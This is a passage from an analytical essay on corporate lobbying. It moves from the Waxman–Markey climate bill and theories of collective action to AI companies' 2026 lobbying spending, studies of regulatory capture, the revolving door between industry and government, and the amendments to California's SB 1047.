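Here r is the return on the company's shares over two days, Δθ is the change in the odds over the same two days, n is the return expected from general market conditions, and e is random error. The aim is to estimate γ, the percentage by which the company's value would change if the bill went from having no chance to being certain to pass. Suppose the odds rise by 10 percentage points and the return on a company's shares is 0.3 percentage points higher than n. Then γ is 0.3 per cent divided by 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the company is an expected winner. If the return had been 0.3 percentage points lower than n, the company would be an expected loser.

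A single such movement is weak evidence, so Meng's main estimates used all the trading days on which the odds were between 20 and 80 per cent. He found that the law would have reduced the total value of American listed companies by about $150 billion. Investors also seemed to understand the bill in some detail. It gave free emission permits to manufacturing sectors whose energy spending exceeded 5 per cent of the value of their output, and companies in sectors just above that threshold did better than those in sectors just below it.

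Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying reports from mid-2009 to the end of 2010. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, as Olson would have predicted, but the relationship differed between winners and losers.

The last step, estimating how lobbying changed the bill's chances, is the hardest because there was only one bill and it failed, so nobody can compare its fate with and without lobbying. Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model in which each company decides how much to spend by weighing the cost against the value of shifting the odds. If companies behave this way, their spending indicates how much influence they expected from an extra dollar. The model implied that expected losers lowered the bill's chances more effectively than expected winners raised them. It also implied diminishing returns for both groups, according to emLab's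 *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary by Meng's research group in Santa Barbara. The model put the bill's chance of passing at 55 per cent with no lobbying and 42 per cent with the lobbying that took place, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute where Rode works.

### From 13 points to $60 billion

To value the lost chance, Meng and Rode took an existing estimate of the climate damage that the bill would have prevented, which was $467 billion in 2018 dollars. The calculation is short:

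55% − 42% = 13 percentage points

0.13 × $467 billion = $60.7 billion.

Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*, and EPIC both mistakenly describe the fall in the chance of passage as "13 percent". The chance fell by 13 percentage points from 55 per cent, a drop of almost a quarter. A 13 per cent fall would be only about 7 points, which would make the cost $33 billion instead of $60 billion.

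Meng and Rode estimate that the bill had a 45 per cent chance of failing without lobbying and a 58 per cent chance with it. The $60 billion is an expected cost, calculated by multiplying that 13-point difference by the $467 billion the world lost when the bill failed. If lobbying would never have rescued a bill that was otherwise going to fail, the chance that it caused this failure is 13 in 58, or about 22 per cent. Their result therefore supports the claim that lobbying hurt the bill's chances, but not the claim that it probably killed the bill.

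The figure also includes only the benefits of avoiding emissions, not the cost. It multiplies the avoided emissions by the Obama administration's estimate of the damage each tonne does. The oil industry's consultants did the opposite, counting costs and leaving out benefits. A net figure would be smaller than $60 billion, but we cannot simply subtract Meng's $150 billion loss to listed companies from the $467 billion, because that loss leaves out consumers and does not measure the cost to society.

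In an earlier version of the work, which Rode summarises, the estimated fall was up to 12 points and the estimated cost was $45 billion. Dividing the cost by the fall gives a total benefit of about $375 billion. Most of the change in cost between the two versions therefore came from the value of the avoided emissions, since the estimated fall hardly changed.

### How much weight it can bear

Meng counted only 143 traders in the betting market, who exchanged contracts worth about $190,000 in all, less than a three-thousandth of what companies spent on lobbying. Two of them did so much of the trading that either might have moved the price. Meng looked for signs of this in several ways and found none. The contract also covered any cap-and-trade law, not just Waxman–Markey, but no other bill was a serious candidate at the time.

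A more doubtful assumption is that the odds of other climate policies did not change with the odds of this bill. If Congress failed to act, EPA was more likely to regulate greenhouse gases by itself, as it later did. A company whose shares rose with the bill's prospects may therefore have been better off with the bill than with EPA rules, but worse off than with no policy at all. Meng tested for such problems, but it is hard to be sure about any single company. In his 2013 draft, shares in the seven companies that spent most on the bill generally fell on days when its chances improved, but in the 2019 study, the two biggest spenders were both expected to gain from it.

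Other events in those 13 months may also have affected the bill. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* mentions the rise of the Tea Party, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which led to the loss of the Democrats' 60th Senate seat. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* adds the BP oil spill. It also notes that the study covers only listed companies. These did about 86 per cent of the lobbying on the bill, and private firms and campaign groups were among those that did the rest.

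The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The $700 million of lobbying, 14 per cent of the federal total for the period, probably had some effect on a bill that fell a few votes short. But the figure of 13 points relies on a model of how companies decide what to spend, and a different model could well give 5 points or 20.

### Why the bigger spenders achieved less

Expected winners spent more than expected losers. General Electric spent $53.7 million, the Californian utility PG&E $49.7 million and Chevron $18 million, according to Contrary Magazine. The largest spenders among the expected losers were FedEx ($35.8 million), Boeing ($27.7 million) and the coal-burning utility American Electric Power ($14.1 million).

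This can be true even though Brulle found that fossil fuel, utility, transport and general business interests outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. Brulle sorted organisations by industry, whereas Meng and Rode sorted companies by how the bill would affect their share prices. PG&E and Chevron are in Brulle's higher-spending group but are also expected winners. Environmental groups make up much of his lower-spending group but do not appear in Meng and Rode's data because they have no shares. Brulle's ratio also covers 17 years, while Meng and Rode's data cover 18 months.

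Meng and Rode suggested to Gabbatiss three reasons why the losers would have been more effective: they may have been better at organising, at gathering information about the bill's consequences or at lobbying on related issues. The data were not enough to distinguish between them. The Senate's rules are another plausible reason. Supporters needed 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, so opponents needed only 41 senators on their side, many of whom were already against the bill.

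If the companies that stand to lose from a climate bill lobby hardest, its sponsors can try to reduce their losses. Waxman–Markey would already have given away about 60 per cent of its permits over the life of the policy, partly to win support. EPIC's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill* describes three ways Meng and Rode considered giving away more: equally to every company, equally to every company that stood to lose, or to those companies in proportion to their losses. The last would have improved the bill's chances most. It would also have rewarded the companies that had most to lose from cutting emissions, and Rode and Meng accept that voters might dislike such an open payment.

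### Companies on both sides

In the study that Brulle cites, Kim, Urpelainen and Yang found that gas-heavy utilities lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010, while coal-heavy ones lobbied against it. Their later paper, *State Policy and Lobbying in a Federal System* (2020), examines lobbying by American electric utilities between 1998 and 2012 over a federal tax credit for renewable energy, which also had utilities on both sides. They argue that when a state supports renewables itself, both sides have less reason to lobby in Washington, because the federal decision then makes less difference.

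The same division appears across industries. In *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (2016), Magali Delmas and colleagues compared companies' greenhouse gas emissions with their lobbying. They found that the dirtiest and cleanest companies lobbied heavily, while those in the middle lobbied less. This fits the idea that companies lobby according to how much they stand to gain or lose. Heavy lobbying on climate is therefore poor evidence that a company opposes climate policy.

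Some companies were on both sides, which Grumbach attributed to hedging. Duke Energy helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups that wanted cap and trade. Until September 2009 it also belonged to the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, which opposed the House bill. Meng and Rode class Duke as an expected loser. Chevron, an expected winner, belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill that summer. Share prices can indicate how investors expect a bill to affect a company, but not what its lobbyists asked for, so some of the "winners'" money may have been spent on lobbying to make the bill more generous to them, or to stop it.

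Division weakens an industry, but here it did only limited good for the public because the bill's industry supporters wanted free permits and favourable terms. Each concession made the bill harder to explain and easier to attack, which is why Wilson expected the sponsors of this kind of law to avoid compromise. Waxman and Markey probably had to make concessions to get the bill through the House.

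### Lobbying beyond one bill

Waxman–Markey was exceptional, so it may be a poor guide to what lobbying usually does. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examined all federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress, using a model in which companies spend money to change a policy's chances of becoming law. The spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on those chances, yet companies earned an average return of more than 130 per cent on it.

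Those two results are compatible because the sums at stake are so large. Suppose a tax provision is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. The expected gain is $2.5 million, so the company's expected return on its lobbying is 150 per cent, even though the provision is barely more likely to pass. High returns to lobbyists' clients are therefore weak evidence that lobbying decides what becomes law.

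Kang's estimate may still be too low as a measure of overall influence. It covers whether policies passed, but not what lobbyists got written into them. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang also allows that influence might keep some policies off the agenda of Congress, and a study of bills would miss cases where a company prevented a bill from being introduced.

The broadest study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. It followed 98 issues that randomly selected Washington lobbyists said they were working on, each for about four years. Most of the issues were obscure, unlike the famous battles researchers tend to pick. Policy did not change at all on about 60 per cent of the 98. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, and the side with more money, staff or members was not consistently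 more likely to win.

Baumgartner and his colleagues found that both sides of an issue were usually mixed coalitions that included rich organisations, so their resources often roughly cancelled out. They did not conclude that money is useless. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, and if wealthy interests won those, they need only defend what they have. This account fits the climate record better than the simpler claim that companies bought results. Burning fossil fuels without paying for the damage was legal and normal before anyone lobbied about climate change, so the companies that profited from it mostly needed policy to stay the same.

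### Conflict between countries, or within them?

Olson's theory can also be applied to climate change by treating countries as the members of the group. Every country benefits when one cuts its emissions, but only that country bears the cost, so each has reason to free-ride on the rest. If this is the main obstacle to climate policy, domestic lobbying matters less, and the remedy is a treaty that punishes free-riders.

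Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that the evidence for the theory that free-riding between countries holds back climate policy is surprisingly weak. Using statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, they found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other governments do, and whether or not a treaty exists to deal with free-riding. They think conflict within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, explains this pattern better. Where the free-riding theory does fit the facts, they argue, the domestic explanation usually fits equally well.

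In 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that left out developing countries. The vote alone does not show whether senators were refusing to let other countries free-ride or responding to industry lobbying. The Global Climate Coalition had been lobbying for that condition, and companies that wanted no treaty would have been happy to set terms that nobody could meet.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions that the standard theory does not make. This is a serious objection, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage to the world, of which $10 falls on one country. That country will make every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, even without a treaty and whatever its neighbours do. It won't make cuts that cost $50 a tonne, although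 the world would gain from them. The country is free-riding even though it has a climate policy. The theory predicts too little action rather than none, so finding that governments act alone does not refute it.

Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They have a point about the burden of proof, because a theory that is consistent with both action and inaction needs some other test.

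One test of free-riding is whether countries do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, compared the climate laws of about 200 countries between 1990 and 2024 and found the reverse. Countries passed more laws after others had passed more, even after he allowed for each country's own trend. His explanation is that governments learn from one another whether green policies are worthwhile. He presents the results as correlations, and a shared cause such as the falling price of solar panels could have led many countries to pass laws at the same time. He also notes that domestic conflict and international free-riding are compatible, since a government can be under pressure from its oil companies and still be tempted to leave climate action to other countries.

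Pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* reports that the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for each tonne pledged by the United States. But the rest of the world also emits far more than the United States, and pledging cuts is much easier than making them.

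Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, offer a clearer way to tell the theories apart. A free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia has reason to oppose those cuts because its main export loses value when others burn less oil. Colgan and his co-authors cite its efforts to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which obstruction explains much better than free-riding does. The same is true of an oil company that campaigns against electric cars abroad.

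Their own theory divides the owners of assets into two groups. Some own things that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and others own things that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Insurers belong mostly to the second group, because they pay out more as extreme weather becomes more common. Many other financial firms own both kinds of asset. Each group wants policies that protect the value of its assets. The conflict is unusual because either group's assets could lose all their value, since a strict enough policy makes a coal mine worthless and enough warming puts a beach house under water. They call this existential politics. Selling the asset does not end the conflict, because the buyer inherits the seller's interest in protecting it.

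Colgan and his colleagues also expect issues to move between the types of politics in Wilson's table over time, whereas Wilson treated each issue as belonging to one type. In the 1980s the owners of property threatened by climate change hardly knew about the threat, so fossil fuel companies faced little organised opposition. As floods and fires become more costly, those owners have more reason to organise. Policy also changes who has power later. A government that subsidises wind farms creates companies that will lobby for wind farms, and one that closes coal mines removes a lobby for coal. Colgan and his colleagues treat assets as a first approximation and accept that culture and institutions matter too. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but still relatively favourable to climate policy.

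### The laws of 2022 and 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 is a rough test of these ideas. It put roughly $370 billion, by official forecasts, into energy and climate programmes, mostly through tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles, factories and carbon capture. It did not cap emissions or set a general carbon price, although it charged some oil and gas operators for leaking methane. Whereas Waxman–Markey would have imposed visible costs on powerful companies, the 2022 law mostly paid companies and spread the cost across taxpayers, which in Wilson's terms is closer to client politics. It went further with the approach of buying off opponents, which Meng and Rode had recommended.

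Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act without a new treaty and while China's emissions were still rising. In July 2025, a Republican Congress repealed much of it in President Trump's tax and spending law. Control of Washington had changed parties in between, but other countries had not suddenly begun to do more or less. This favours Aklin and Mildenberger's emphasis on domestic politics, though it does not rule out free-riding as a reason why both parties' policies fell short of what the world needed.

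The asset theory fits the outcome less well. By 2025 the credits had attracted a great deal of investment, much of it in Republican districts, so under the theory the new owners should have defended them. Some tried, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the credits, but almost all of them later voted for the law that cut them. The law ended credits for electric vehicles that September and required wind and solar projects to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

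The parts that survived fit the theory better. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits into the 2030s, subject to new restrictions on foreign suppliers. Carbon capture, in which oil companies had invested, also kept its credit, and Congress put off the methane charge until 2034. This is roughly what one would expect if established energy companies had more influence than new ones. But Republicans also had their own reasons to prefer nuclear power to wind, and the pattern does not prove that lobbying produced it. Colgan and his colleagues had allowed for policy to fluctuate when neither side dominates. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute with a single reversal.

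Voting rules explain some of what the theories of interest leave out. Waxman–Markey needed 60 votes in the Senate. The laws of 2022 and 2025 went through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, and both passed the Senate 51–50 with the vice-president breaking a tie. Democrats had 59 senators in the summer of 2010, so under reconciliation they could have lost nine of them and still passed the bill. But in April 2009 the Senate had voted 67–31 against using reconciliation for cap and trade. More than 20 Democrats voted with the majority, many of them from states that mined coal or depended on heavy industry.

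## How do AI companies lobby, and how much do they spend on it?

Brulle and Meng studied climate lobbying using disclosure reports that also cover AI. Companies with their own lobbyists file these reports every quarter and must say whether they contacted Congress, the White House or a federal agency. They do not have to divide their spending by subject, so the reports show a company's total lobbying fairly well but are a poor guide to how much of it concerned AI.

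### What the companies spent in 2026

The frontier AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are new to lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.2 million, almost double its earlier level, and Anthropic spent $3.5 million, almost triple, according to a Financial Times report cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

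Larger technology companies still spend more. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiled the figures below. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists those for the second quarter, and Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* lists those for the first.

| Federal lobbying in 2026 ($ million) | January–March | April–June |
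|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

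Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts it at about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same companies in that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. An Albanian news report, 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), gives nearly $6 million for the third quarter.

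Counts for Google differ too. Issue One reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second quarter, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's spending at $3.6 million. Some of the gaps may come from double counting. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, and a company's total should already include what it paid them, so adding the two inflates the result. Alphabet's other businesses may also explain part of its higher figure. Spending clearly rose in 2026, but comparisons between companies or quarters need numbers from the same count.

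Axios reported that Anthropic lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, and that its lobbyists met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. AI companies have many bills to lobby on. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from AI.

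### Why these totals are not AI lobbying

Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). But it lobbies on many subjects. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that in one quarter of 2025 Meta lobbied on subjects including misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety, while Amazon lobbied on telehealth and music licensing, and Google on online advertising and piracy.

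Any comparison of Meta's AI lobbying with that of a company whose only business is AI depends heavily on how much of Meta's lobbying spending went to AI. Meta spent about $13 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. If roughly a quarter of that went to AI, Meta and Anthropic spent about the same on AI lobbying, but if a tenth did, Anthropic spent more than twice as much as Meta. The disclosure reports do not show which share is closer to the actual one.

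Brulle's method of counting the reports that mention certain terms would not solve the problem. A large technology company's own quarterly report covers all its lobbying subjects at once, so the method would count the whole report even if it mentioned AI only once. It would probably attribute nearly all of Meta's lobbying spending to AI.

Bloomberg Government attempted a narrower count and found that organisations paid lobbyists almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025. Technology companies spent $109 million on lobbying on all subjects that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). The AI figure can be larger because it includes many organisations outside the technology industry.

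The $130 million is hard to compare with Brulle's peak of $362 million for climate lobbying in 2009, because the two counts use different methods and a climate bill nearly passed that year. Total lobbying budgets are fairer to compare. American utilities, which spent more on climate lobbying than any other industry in Brulle's data, were on track to spend $150 million on all subjects in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending. That figure covers a whole sector, while the $109 million covers only technology companies that Bloomberg chose to follow. At most, the comparison suggests that the technology companies now lobby on a similar scale to an older and more heavily regulated industry.

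Counts of lobbyists are also hard to interpret. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues at the federal level in 2025. Even if all 324 lobbyists for the six companies worked on AI, they would make up less than a tenth of that number. Some of the others work for trade associations that the same companies fund, but many represent banks, hospitals, universities and others that use AI or worry about it. In Brussels, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, estimate that the whole technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying. That figure also covers every subject, including competition law, advertising and privacy.

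Federal lobbying reports leave out lobbying of state governments, election spending, and indirect work such as advertising. Election spending is much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

### Who lobbies on the other side

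Olson's theory suggests that AI companies should face the strongest opposition where AI threatens another concentrated interest, such as the music industry. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, paid more than Apple or Anthropic did, by Bloomberg Government's count. That count must leave out some lobbying, since Apple spent $2.5 million on all subjects in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The music groups want to stop AI companies from training on copyrighted work without permission. Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, told Bloomberg that weaker protection would mean "giving away American IP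 to the rest of the world".

The public's interest in safe AI is much more diffuse, and the groups that lobby for it depend largely on donations. They include general campaigners such as Public Citizen and specialists such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A few wealthy donors can partly solve the free-riding problem, as the largest firm in Olson's theory does for smaller firms, but those donors then decide which risks get attention.

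No group that campaigns mainly for AI safety spends close to as much on lobbying as Meta. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, because the music industry is spending money to get stricter copyright rules, and some AI companies say they favour more oversight.

### What experts and press reports say about influence

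Lobbying spending covers only part of what companies do to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how American AI companies might capture regulation. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Most of these outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to rules that keep rivals out. The table shows how many of the 17 experts raised each channel of influence.

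| Channel | Experts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials think about, and in what terms |
| Advocacy | 13 | They press officials directly for particular decisions, as lobbyists do |
| Academic capture | 10 | They influence research through funding, jobs or access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | They control what officials learn about the technology |
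| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people whose success or expertise they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | They influence how the press covers AI |

The interviews are useful because some of these methods leave little trace in public records. But the numbers show only how many people mentioned a method, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Only two more people mentioned agenda-setting than advocacy, and interviews with another 17 people could easily have reversed the order. The study is also from 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby and were not yet involved in large election campaigns.

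In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had compiled from earlier research and media reports. The articles were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article.

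The two most common groups were "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". In narrative capture, somebody portrays regulation as unnecessary or excessive, typically by saying that it stifles innovation. Elusion of law covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also describe retaliation against whistleblowers and critics, donations to political parties, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate.

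A sample like this can show that a tactic exists and provide examples, but not how common it is. Journalists can report public arguments much more easily than private meetings, and a summit is an occasion for public arguments, so it is unsurprising that narratives appeared most often. The articles also cover only four events and may miss the quieter bargaining between them.

A larger difficulty is that the 249 instances are best understood as possible means of capture. A company that says a rule would stifle innovation may be right, and saying so is ordinary advocacy, which falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Some disputed interpretations of copyright law may also turn out to be correct. Officials may even agree with companies for their own reasons. Birhane and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, openly called for deregulation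 in October 2025, but that could reflect worries about Europe's economy as much as corporate pressure.

### What companies write to regulators

US agencies must usually publish a draft rule, invite written comments and consider them before deciding. Well-resourced companies could exploit this process by submitting more technical material than officials or opponents can check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines comments on AI for signs of information capture.

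The researchers began with 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. Removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source the remaining comments cited, and checked it against 107 documents they had labelled by hand. They compared types of commenter using a statistical model that adjusted for the comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

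Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for academic research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited laws and legal cases more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that firms make the general argument themselves and leave the legal detail to their associations.

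Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities, although the figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

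These results are evidence against the idea that companies capture AI policy by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence through public comments alone, but companies could still gain an advantage from information in other ways. For example, a developer can write from its own experience that a proposed test would be unworkable, without citing anything, and officials may be unable to check. A company that cites fewer sources could therefore have weak evidence, or strong evidence that outsiders can't see. The "business" category also covered every firm that commented, not just AI developers, and websites, the most commonly cited kind of source, could include anything from a company's technical report to a news article.

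Tran and colleagues claim more than their data support when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen a decision-maker's range of options. They counted the sources cited in comments but did not record which policies the comments recommended, and a campaign group can cite 50 varied sources to support one demand.

They also could not test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Earlier research is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect the rule from a legal challenge.

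### Why officials depend on the companies

The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the information that regulators most need about it. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests and what went wrong when staff used it. To check this, an official needs access to the model, a lot of computing power and people who know how to test it. Without them, the official has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. A company can benefit from this without lying, for example by sharing a test its model does well on and leaving out one it does poorly on.

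At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several of them had not given the British government's testers that access. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models. The agreements made the government less dependent on company claims, but the companies could have declined to sign them.

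Dependence on this scale makes regulatory capture easier but is not itself capture. Drug regulators also rely on manufacturers' data, but they can require specific trials and refuse approval if the data are poor. An agency without those powers is less able to dispute a company's claims about what its technology can do.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and creating industry-independent funding for AI research and policy work. They also propose stronger transparency and ethics rules, better access to policymakers for civil society, and other procedural safeguards. Building expertise is probably the most important recommendation, because officials who can test a model themselves rely less on the company's claims about it. It is also awkward to carry out, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to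 work, for the companies, which pay far more than governments do.

### Movement between companies and government

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios was the US government's chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He returned to government in 2025 to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sriram Krishnan went from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, to advising the White House on AI.

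Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. As Britain's prime minister, he had hosted the 2023 AI safety summit and set up the country's AI Safety Institute. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs barred him from lobbying the British government for two years after he left office.

Some tech executives advise the government while keeping their company jobs. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg joined a White House advisory council on AI alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. It also says the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying to the Senate about child safety in July 2026, which it calls protection the companies bought with political spending. The appointments show unusual access, but Issue One infers the link to spending, and a president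 who wants to promote American AI might well consult the same people anyway.

Such moves can help a company. A former official knows which colleague will decide a question and how to argue a case to them, while a former employee may carry the industry's assumptions into government. An official who hopes to work for a company later may go easy on it. But that hope could also encourage the official to master a complicated subject and enforce the rules well, since companies value that expertise too. Christiano had spent years warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so his time at OpenAI is a poor guide to the policies he would favour.

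People worried about AI risks have also paid for staff in government. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the institute and its funder were promoting rules that might suit the largest developers. Defenders replied that Congress badly needed people who understood the technology.

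Under American law, senior officials who leave government may not lobby their former department for a year, and the most senior face a two-year ban on lobbying a wider range of officials. Neither rule stops them from advising a company on what its lobbyists should say.

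## Which AI rules did companies manage to change?

Lobbying budgets and job moves are evidence that companies tried to influence AI policy, but not of what they obtained. Legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills, and several AI companies put their requests in letters, so readers can often compare a draft, the requests of named companies and the final text, and then consider what else could explain the changes.

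### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon. By July it covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have to test these models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm occurred.

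Anthropic (2024) asked for most of this to change in a letter of 23 July. It argued that companies were still learning how to write safety plans, so officials might well get the contents wrong if they dictated them. It wanted developers to have to publish a plan but choose its contents themselves. Under its proposal, the state would act before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a developer whose poor plan had contributed to it would share the liability.

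Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later, "in response to industry advice", according to Bustamante. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care", and a court would consider the quality of their safety plans when deciding whether they had. The main penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These changes followed Anthropic's letter closely. But the bill kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and required yearly outside audits. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

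Anthropic asked in writing for changes and got many of them within weeks, which is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the public may not have lost anything. Detailed rules based on an immature science might not have protected anyone, and Anthropic still wanted developers to pay if their negligence contributed to a disaster.

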